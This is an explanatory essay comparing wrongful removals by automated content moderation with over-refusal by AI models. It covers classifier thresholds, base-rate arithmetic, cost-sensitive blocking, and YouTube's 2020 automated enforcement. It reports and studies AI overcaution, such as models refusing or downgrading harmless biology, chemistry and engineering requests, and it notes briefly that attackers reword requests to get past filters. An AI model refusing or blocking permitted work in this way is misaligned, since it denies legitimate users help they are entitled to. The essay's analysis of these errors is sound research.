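# Over-enforcement in automated content moderation as a precedent for over-refusal in AI models

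## What over-enforcement and over-refusal are

Over-enforcement happens when a social media platform acts against posts or accounts that did not break its rules. Over-refusal is the similar mistake in AI models, when the system declines, blocks or downgrades a harmless request. Both arise from automation. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, far more than the company's reviewers could read. Platforms therefore rely for much of the work on classifiers, programs that estimate how likely an item is to belong to a forbidden category. AI developers now use similar classifiers around their models and also train the models themselves to refuse.

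Platforms faced over-enforcement several years before AI developers faced over-refusal, and company reports, outside rulings and experiments document what happened. How much we can learn from them about AI models depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

### How a platform removes a post

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) separates prediction from the decision that follows. When someone uploads a photograph, one model predicts whether it is, say, hate speech. Another system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer.

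The decision depends on a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A platform might delete everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone (the numbers are invented). The company can change these thresholds at any time. After the attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed violent content from Israel and Gaza, according to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took anything down.

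Human reviewers, where platforms use them, catch many of the mistakes that automated systems make. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reported that the company's reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos each quarter. The reviewers' decisions also help train the classifier, so a platform that drops human review loses both a check on the classifier's decisions and a source of corrections for training it.

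If Meta removes the post, the author gets a notice and sometimes a strike, which is a mark against the account. The author may appeal, though a person does not always read the appeal. A small number of cases reach the Oversight Board, which can order Meta to restore a post. People do a shrinking share of this work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, sets out a plan to move gradually to "AI-first enforcement" and keep people for high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against the loss of an account.

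### How an AI system declines a request

An AI model can learn to refuse during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice of training a model to either answer a request in full or refuse it outright, based largely on the intent its wording implied. The paper compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering calculation, but refused when it began with "Tell me how to". One response must be wrong, because o3 either refused a harmless request or answered a dangerous one. Unlike a platform's threshold, a boundary learned this way can't be moved with a single setting, so changing it generally requires more training.

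A separate classifier is closer to what platforms use. It scores the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and stops the exchange when the score is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such filters for Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) while keeping wrongful blocks under fixed limits.

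Newer systems add stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied that model, describes its cybersecurity filter. A small probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. This is YouTube's flag-and-review arrangement with a language model in place of the human reviewer. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic notes in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

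Another method is fallback, in which the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes all of these methods for a single model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Classifiers monitor for suspicious activity, and high-risk traffic goes to the weaker GPT-5.2. Anthropic similarly routes flagged requests from its Fable models to its less powerful Opus models and tells the user. Its launch post for Fable 5 called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is surely true for easy questions, which the weaker model may answer just as well. On hard questions, the user loses the abilities they came for, so downgrading a harmless request still counts as over-refusal.

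### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter looks at 1,000 items, of which 50 are harmful. (For a platform, read "harmful" as "against the rules".)

| | Blocked or removed | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (50) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Harmless (950) | 20 false positives | 930 true negatives |

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier treats as harmful. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that it lets through. The usual measures all come from these four cells:

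- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter stops: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that really were harmful: 40 of 60, or about 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks: 20 of 950, or about 2%.

This filter's 20 mistaken blocks make up a third of everything it blocks, but only about one in fifty of the harmless items it checks. The gap between those two figures depends heavily on the base rate of harmful items.

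This matters because the two industries tend to publish different numbers. Meta reports precision, while AI developers more often report a share of traffic. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. Converting one kind of figure into the other requires knowing how many items were harmful.

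### Rules misapplied and rules drawn broadly

Every cell in the table depends on what someone, usually the company, has decided counts as harmful. A person whose post is removed or whose question goes unanswered cannot easily tell whether the system misapplied a rule or correctly applied one that the company deliberately made broad. The company sees these as very different, and its formal error measures tend to cover only misapplied rules.

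Meta explains in *Precision* that it samples posts it has acted on and has people label them as violating or not "according to our policies". For some samples, two people label the posts and a third breaks ties. The procedure checks only whether enforcement followed the rules, so removing a harmless photograph that a rule forbids raises Meta's precision.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 likewise defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The company also writes there that it has chosen a wider safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Under that definition, blocks inside the margin don't count as false positives.

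Anthropic does not always use "false positive" this way. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also applies the term to deliberate blocks. The launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, uses it for any case "where the system flags benign content", and Anthropic credits part of the latest reduction to letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which is a rule change rather than an improvement in accuracy. The distinction is also unclear in Anthropic's detailed list of cybersecurity uses, which says the classifiers are not meant to block benign work such as debugging but describes any such blocks as probable false positives that are "part of the safety margin". Anyone comparing two of Anthropic's figures has to check which meaning applies to each.

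Over-enforcement and over-refusal are judged by different standards. Over-enforcement means acting against content that the platform's own rules allow, while over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, even if the developer's policy calls for refusal. Moderation error figures therefore leave out harmless posts removed under overly broad rules, but a full count of over-refusals would include harmless requests refused under overly broad policies. Comparing the raw rates would make platforms look better than they should.

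Three cases test the distinction. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an image to Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier removed it. The Oversight Board found in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that Facebook's rules expressly allowed such pictures for breast cancer awareness, and that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written on the image in Portuguese. Facebook agreed that it had made a mistake.

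That looks like a simple misapplication of the rule, but the rule itself was also flawed. Instagram's guidelines, which the removal notice quoted to the user, did not mention the breast cancer exception. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021) argued in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA* that the removal was not an isolated incident and was partly the fault of a policy that removes nudity by default and makes few exceptions.

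A student who asked Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 how mitochondria supply a cell with energy would probably have had the question sent to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier would have been correctly applying a broad rule, even if nobody at Anthropic thought the question dangerous. In August the company narrowed the classifier so that people learning about biology would get through. If the same question were blocked in September, that would be a false positive even in the narrow sense, because Anthropic no longer intended to block it, though it had been just as harmless in June.

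A more accurate classifier would have kept the breast cancer photograph up, but it would do little for a chemist who asks Fable 5.2 for help designing a drug. Anthropic's help page lists drug design among the subjects the company means to block, and Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional drug development. Its reasoning is that helpful and harmful work can look the same. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The chemist's request is harmless, so blocking it is over-refusal by the definition used here. But the same words from someone else might not be harmless, and a classifier that uses only the words cannot tell the two people apart, however accurate it becomes. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate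 researchers. Both companies offer looser safeguards to vetted users, which amounts to checking who is asking.

### Where the two settings differ

A post is public, while an AI model's answer is usually private. Wrongly removing a post therefore hurts both the person who posted it and everyone who would have seen it. The Brazilian campaign was meant to reach other people, and the Oversight Board tied its removal to the right to health as well as to free expression. A wrongful refusal mostly hurts the person who asked, although that person may be a doctor or a programmer whose work others depend on. A violent video that a platform misses can do harm simply because strangers watch it, whereas a dangerous answer generally does harm only through what the user does next.

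Over-enforcement and over-refusal also differ in timing, though less than it first appears. Platforms mostly act on existing content that they can restore. Facebook restored the breast cancer post in December, after the October campaign had ended. A model refuses before there is any answer, so there is nothing to restore and no direct counterpart to the reinstatement rate (the share of appealed removals that a platform reverses). But Meta often removes posts before anyone has seen them, and Anthropic's filters sometimes cut off an answer partway through.

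AI users can also rephrase. Anthropic suggests editing a blocked message and trying again, and OpenAI advises people with legitimate requests to narrow them and leave out unnecessary detail. This takes seconds, while an appeal can take weeks, so many wrongful refusals do little harm. A simple count of refusals would also be misleading, since one person may be refused twice before succeeding. But attackers can also reword a harmful request until something gets through, and developers respond by refusing more requests that resemble harmful ones. Retrying can also have consequences for the user. At OpenAI, a run of requests that look risky can bring temporary extra checks on everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity.

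Finally, a model can give part of an answer. Platforms have some middle options, such as demoting a post, but they do not normally rewrite it. Yuan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Their reward for each response is

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. A safe but curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 earns 0.6. (These scores are invented for illustration.) The model therefore has a reason to give whatever help the policy allows. In tests on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, they found that this training made answers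 more helpful and also made them safer on requests that could serve either good or bad ends.

Some work on gentler refusals does not reduce over-refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses, so people who are wrongly refused are treated better but still don't get an answer.

### What the precedent is supposed to show

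People who treat content moderation as a warning for AI models rely on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Platforms and AI developers face the same trade-off. With a given classifier, letting fewer harmful items through means stopping more harmless ones. Meta wrote in 2022 that technology set too aggressively would remove millions of innocent posts, and that a looser setting would miss near-copies of known violations. Anthropic justifies its safety margin in almost the same terms.

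2. Under pressure, operators choose to block too much. When YouTube lost much of its review capacity in 2020, it decided to "cast a wider net", knowing that it would remove some innocent videos. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5. The contestable words are "too much", since both companies judged the extra errors worth accepting. Pressure can also push the other way, as Zuckerberg's 2025 announcement suggests.

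3. The errors fall unevenly. The Oversight Board observed that Facebook's nudity rules treat male and female nipples differently, so that inaccurate enforcement falls harder on women. With AI models the most visible unevenness so far is by subject, with biologists and security researchers bearing most of it. Whether dialect or identity matters as well is a separate question, and answering it takes controlled tests.

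4. Operators correct their errors mainly when someone with leverage complains. The Brazilian user appealed and got nowhere, and Facebook learned of its mistake only when the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta then improved its detection of breast cancer text in images. In one 30-day period in 2023 the change sent 2,500 more items to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. The case fits the claim well, but it is one case, and the Board picked it. Anthropic says that reports from ordinary users help it to narrow its safeguards. If such reports regularly bring changes without outside pressure, the claim is wrong for AI models, or at least too strong.

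## How the choice of threshold trades one error for another

The filter in the earlier example stopped 40 of 50 harmful items and 20 of 950 harmless ones. Suppose its threshold was 0.7, and the company also tried a stricter and a looser setting (the figures are again invented).

| Threshold | Harmful items blocked (of 50) | Harmless items blocked (of 950) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
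| 0.9 | 25 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 120 | 96% | 29% |

Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, because the filter still blocks everything it blocked before. Precision usually falls, because the classifier rated the newly blocked posts as less likely to break the rules. But if the classifier gives its highest scores to some harmless posts, such as posts that quote a slur in order to report it, lowering the threshold below those scores can raise precision at first.

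The trade-off also gets worse as the threshold drops. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 15 more harmful items and blocks 15 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches only 8 more harmful items but blocks another 100 harmless ones.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from a filter that blocks nothing, with both rates at zero, to one that blocks everything, with both at 100%. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along its curve. A better classifier has a higher curve, so recall and precision can improve together. For example, a new version of the filter that caught 45 of the 50 harmful items and wrongly blocked 15 harmless ones would have 90% recall and 75% precision, which the old version could not achieve at any threshold.

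Real classifiers differ both in overall quality and in how they trade one error for the other. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open general-purpose language models as moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B missed about as few harmful items as Llama but flagged only 27% of the harmless ones, so it was the better moderator of the two. The choice between Gemma and OLMo depends on which error matters more. Across the models, fewer false alarms tended to go with more misses, a pattern that benchmarks of over-refusal also look for.

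A company that reports higher recall may therefore have built a better filter or just lowered its threshold, and only the false positive rate on the same traffic can show which. YouTube, by flagging more content in 2020, and Anthropic, by using a safety margin, both accepted more wrongful blocks to reduce misses. Human review, or a check on who is asking, can reduce both errors.

### Why most blocks can be wrong when harm is rare

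Suppose an AI developer's filter handles 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. The filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

- There are 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 950 of them.
- There are 9,999,000 harmless requests, and the filter blocks 1% of them, or 99,990.
- Precision is 950 / (950 + 99,990), or about 0.9%.

More than 99 of every 100 blocks are wrong, even though the filter handles 99 of every 100 harmless requests correctly. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

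precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When dangerous requests are rare (small b), wrongful blocks far outnumber correct ones unless the false positive rate f is also very low. Improving recall alone hardly helps, because a filter that caught all 1,000 dangerous requests would still have a precision of only about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% helps much more, leaving 9,999 wrongful blocks and raising precision to about 9%. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

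A second model can reduce false positives by rechecking the requests that the first stage flags. If it correctly clears nine in ten of the harmless ones, the combined false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. It will usually clear some dangerous requests as well, so recall drops a little.

Now give the same filter to a platform where 1% of 10 million posts break the rules.

| Setting | Base rate | False positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Precision |
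|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| AI model | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Platform | 1 in 100 | 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| Platform | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 49% on the platform and 0.9% at the AI developer, even though the two filters are equally accurate and each stops 1 in 100 harmless items. Precision figures from the two settings therefore can't be compared directly. Comparing precision over time on one platform can also mislead. If half the rule-breaking posts disappeared, precision would fall from 49% to 32%, although the filter would treat the remaining posts as before.

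False positive rates are more comparable across settings, but they depend on the mix of harmless items. An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate on one topic. If biology questions made up 2% of harmless requests and accounted for all the wrongful blocks, an overall false positive rate of 1% would mean that the filter blocked half of all harmless biology questions.

The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem, which computer security researchers applied well before AI models needed filters. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) credits the idea to earlier work by Matthews and introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease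 is, which is the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each touching ten records, would make 20 of those records suspicious. Even if a detector caught every one, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave a third of its alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that such systems were limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to spot intrusions.

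The worry there was that a security officer would soon ignore the alarms. That worry doesn't apply to an automatic filter, which acts without anyone having to read the alarms. Its mistakes instead harm the people it wrongly blocks, and the operator may hardly notice.

### When a block is worth its cost

Low precision does not by itself make a filter a mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard rule, which is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Letting the request through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

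(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the operator should block any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%, so the operator should block even a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

We can use the same weighting of errors to judge whether the AI filter above, with its 1% false positive rate, is worth running. If a wrongful block counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 999, the 1,000 misses without the filter add up to 999,000 units. With the filter, 50 misses and 99,990 wrongful blocks add up to about 150,000, which is 85% less, even though the filter's precision is below 1%. But if a miss is only ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter raises the total from 10,000 units to about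 100,000. The total is the same with or without the filter when a miss is about 105 times as bad as a wrongful block.

The harm from an error can vary from item to item. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount if the purchase is honest and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%. By the same reasoning, a filter for weapons questions should have a lower threshold than a filter for spam.

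In the full version of the rule, each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C_FN is the harm that blocking would have prevented, which may be small if the user can get the same answer elsewhere. C_FP is what a harmless user loses by being blocked. A developer that reduces this loss, for example with a good fallback model, has a reason to lower the threshold and refuse more often. Halving C_FP in the 999-to-1 case also halves the threshold, to about 0.05%.

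The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't one. On average, the models that Hu tested expressed 94% confidence and were right 74% of the time. A simple correction, fitted separately to each model, cut this kind of error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Even a corrected score can fail when the base rate changes. Elkan proved a formula for adjusting it, assuming that harmful items and harmless items each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. A score of 99% that was accurate when half the items were harmful becomes about 1% when only 1 in 10,000 is, which is the same effect as in Axelsson's medical test. A developer who tuned a filter on a balanced test set and applied the cost rule to its scores without adjusting them would block far too much.

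### Putting a catastrophe into the formula

When a miss might contribute to a catastrophe, the rule can set a threshold too low for any classifier to apply reliably. Suppose a developer judges that a certain disaster would be as bad as 10 billion wrongful refusals. Setting C_FN to that number gives a threshold of about one in 10 billion. No classifier can distinguish a request with that probability of harm from one with a probability of one in a million, so in practice the filter would block nearly everything it covers.

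That entry is too large, because most of the dangerous requests that get through do not end in disaster. It should be the size of the disaster multiplied by the chance that one miss causes it. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, C_FN is 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, C_FN is 100,000 and the threshold is about 0.001%. The second threshold is a hundredth of the first, and there is unlikely to be enough evidence to choose between the two chances.

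Caution can be reasonable because a disaster may be irreversible, while most refused users can try again. But wrongful refusals can also cause large losses, for instance by delaying work on a drug. A comparison that treats every wrongful refusal as a minor annoyance, but assumes the worst possible result whenever a harmful request gets through, is biased toward a strict threshold from the start.

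Developers can avoid stating how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block by capping the false positive rate and then catching as much as they can, as Anthropic's researchers did for Constitutional Classifiers. The threshold they end up with still implies a ratio. If the scores are true probabilities, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrongful block. A platform that deletes posts scoring above 0.95 and leaves the rest alone is treating a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss.

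### Who sets the costs

The operator usually chooses the threshold, and the costs it considers differ from those other people bear. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) explains how the law can widen this gap. Hosting any single post is worth very little to a platform. If a law punishes the platform for each unlawful post it leaves up, the cost of a false negative (C_FN) is large for the platform and the cost of a false positive (C_FP) is close to zero, so it minimizes its expected cost by removing anything doubtful. Short legal deadlines for removal have a similar effect, because only automated tools can meet them. Lawmakers who impose such rules are choosing a threshold, though they seldom describe it that way.

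AI developers have a somewhat better commercial reason to care about false positives. The person refused is often a paying customer who can take the request to a competitor, while someone harmed by a dangerous answer may not be a customer. It is hard to say in advance how far this offsets the fear of being blamed for a disaster.

An operator can also let its customers choose the threshold. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, offered them a tool that compares uploads with known images of child sexual abuse. Looser matching would catch more altered copies, but false matches could waste the time of the people who investigate reports, so the loosest setting was not obviously the best even for material that almost everyone wants removed. As Douek recounts, Cloudflare let each site set its own threshold because sites differ in their risks and in their capacity to review matches.

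The best choice of classifier also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu added up the two errors for each of six models at different base rates. When 1% of content was harmful, OLMo had the lowest total even with a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, although it misses more than half of harmful content. Given Hu's error rates, the larger Qwen2.5-32B does better than OLMo once a miss is counted as about 19 times as bad.

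### Choosing which errors to make

Douek's central argument is that all moderation at scale involves choices like these, and that platforms and their critics should say so openly. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes at that volume. In March 2020, the company banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop profiteering. Its automated systems then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask advertisements kept running. Critics could point to either error as proof of failure. Douek argues that a ban at this scale will always produce both, so the useful questions are how many of each to accept and which kind to prefer.

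Error rates therefore matter when writing a rule as well as when enforcing it. Facebook spent nearly a year on its ban on white nationalism, largely working out what other speech the rule might cover. If no version of a rule can be enforced with tolerable accuracy, that may be a reason to drop the rule, or to restrict the feature that makes it necessary. Douek cites spam filters as a trade-off the public has accepted. They regularly catch legitimate email, but hardly anyone wants to abolish them.

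Many people who think of free speech as an individual right object to this approach. They argue that removing someone's lawful post wrongs that person, even if the same threshold stopped a thousand scams. Douek cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that weighing a right against other interests denies that it is a right. The legal scholar John Hart Ely summed up American free speech law as holding "that false-positives are not to be tolerated".

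Douek replies that no legal system guarantees correct decisions, and that rules such as the burden of proof already determine which mistakes courts make more often. A system designed to allow for some errors may make fewer than one presented as error-free. Refusing to weigh speech against other interests would not stop platforms from doing so, but it would hide how they do it.

That reply shows that errors are unavoidable, but the people who suffer them may still be owed something. A court that convicts the wrong person must still release them. Douek accepts part of this, and asks platforms to publish their error rates and provide a reliable way to reverse mistakes. The objection is strongest when the same people are blocked repeatedly, because the benefits and burdens then never even out. It is weaker for AI models, since refusing a question usually doesn't silence anyone.

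The claim that errors are inevitable can also become an excuse. In 2020 Facebook left up a militia's event page that called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake. It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for two thirds of all event reports that day. Douek treats the case as a system failure that no reasonable error rate would excuse.

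### When people try to evade the filter

The calculations so far assume that harmful items keep the same scores whatever the operator does, but people who want to get past a filter change what they send. After the 2019 Christchurch massacre, users altered the attacker's video to escape detection and uploaded at least 800 visibly different versions to Facebook.

In the table that opened this section, a threshold of 0.7 caught 40 of 50 harmful items. Suppose that evasion lowers the scores of harmful items, so that 0.7 now catches only 25. To catch 40 again, the operator must lower the threshold to 0.5. The filter then blocks 120 harmless items instead of 20, even though harmless users have changed nothing. Recall returns to 80%, but precision falls from 67% to 25%.

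Axelsson described the same pressure in intrusion detection. Attackers vary their methods once they learn what a detector detects, and a broader description of an attack catches more variations but also raises more false alarms. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter catches each attempt with a probability of 95%, and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within about 14 tries. At 99% it takes about 69. Real attempts aren't independent, and operators can suspend an account long before then, but the calculation shows why developers want much higher recall than would satisfy them if an attacker had only one try.

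Tests can understate false alarms. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks the systems had not seen before, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless behaviour.

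### Classifiers that fail when false positives must be rare

Because harmful requests are so rare, AI developers need a classifier that performs well when it may block only a very small share of harmless traffic. A classifier with better average accuracy can perform worse under that limit. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this by comparing models that write out their reasoning before classifying a text with the same kinds of models answering directly. One test used versions of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe prompts and responses.

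| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall when at most 1% of safe items are flagged | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning improved accuracy but cut recall by almost two thirds when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of safe items. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which would mean about 1.5 million wrongful blocks on the 10 million requests considered earlier. At the stricter threshold, it would catch only 138 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, compared with 400 for the version that answered directly.

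The cause seems to be overconfidence. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even for items the model got wrong. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a short YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The model first gave it a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as its reasoning moved on to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. When harmless items score that high, the operator has to raise the threshold above them, and most of the harmful items then fall below it.

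The pattern did not hold in every test. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could spot answers that their source documents did not support. On one set of questions about Covid, reasoning raised the recall of the model QwQ-32B from 26.6% to 70.6% at the 1% limit, because the model made few false alarms on those questions to begin with. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked better than using either alone. Across all the tests of unsupported answers, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with the average. The study covered a limited set of open models, and larger systems may behave differently.

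Even a 1% limit is loose compared with the base-rate example, where a filter needed a false positive rate near 0.01% for half its blocks to be right. If a filter makes no mistakes on n harmless test items, its developer can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless items without an error. Each of the seven benchmarks that Hu combined contributed about 100 such items.

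## What happened when platforms lost their human reviewers in 2020

In March 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic closed the offices where the largest platforms' reviewers worked, and the platforms had to decide quickly which kinds of errors to accept. For months, software made many decisions that people would normally have made or checked. The companies later published figures that show part of what happened.

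### The warnings in March

On March 16, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter warned that relying more on automated moderation would lead to more wrongful removals, as Dave reported in *Social media giants warn of AI content moderation errors* (2020). Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* describes YouTube's automated systems as "not always as accurate or granular" as human reviewers. Twitter promised not to permanently suspend any account based solely on an automated decision.

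Facebook's statements were vaguer. It first wrote that users were unlikely to notice much difference, but three days later said it expected "to make more mistakes", according to WITNESS (2020), a human rights group that collected the three companies' statements. Facebook added that users could say they disagreed with a removal, but that it probably wouldn't review the post again.

In Facebook's *March 18 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020), Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that reviewers could not do the work from home because some of the material raised privacy problems and some was so distressing that Facebook wanted people to view it only where they had psychological support. Facebook moved the review of posts about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism from contractors to its own employees. Zuckerberg expected enforcement to weaken mainly in less urgent categories.

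When a platform loses its reviewers, whether it over-enforces depends on what it does with the posts they would have reviewed. In the earlier example of a filter with three possible thresholds, the platform might delete everything above 0.9 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.9 to a reviewer. That middle band holds 15 harmful posts and 15 harmless ones, and perfect reviewers would delete only the harmful ones. Without reviewers, the platform can delete the whole band, including the 15 harmless posts, or leave it all up, including the 15 harmful ones. An AI developer that uses a second model as its reviewer would still have that model during a pandemic, but it has to decide what to do with requests that the model can't classify confidently.

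### YouTube's decision to remove more

In an August 2020 post, YouTube said it had two options when it had fewer human reviewers. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more rule-breaking videos online, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. It chose the second. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

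YouTube also tried to make each mistaken removal less harmful. In its March announcement, it promised not to issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. It later assigned extra staff to appeals. Under the cost rule, less harmful mistakes also justify a lower threshold for removal. But YouTube also warned in the announcement that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search results or recommendations, and a count of removals doesn't include these restrictions.

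The totals below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the figures for violent extremism come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 |
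| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 | 3.5 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 2.0 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 | 3.9 |
| Reinstatement rate | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.0 |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1 |

YouTube's post said removals were "more than double" the previous quarter's, but these totals rose by 87%. TheWrap reported 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which would fit YouTube's wording, but other outlets reported about 6 million. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections to the data, lists no later revision of either quarter's removals. The most likely explanation is that the post was loosely worded.

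YouTube's removals in the first quarter of 2020 were also unusually low, about two million videos below normal, according to WARC (2020), a marketing research service. The second quarter of 2019 is a better baseline. YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos that quarter, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were about 27% higher.

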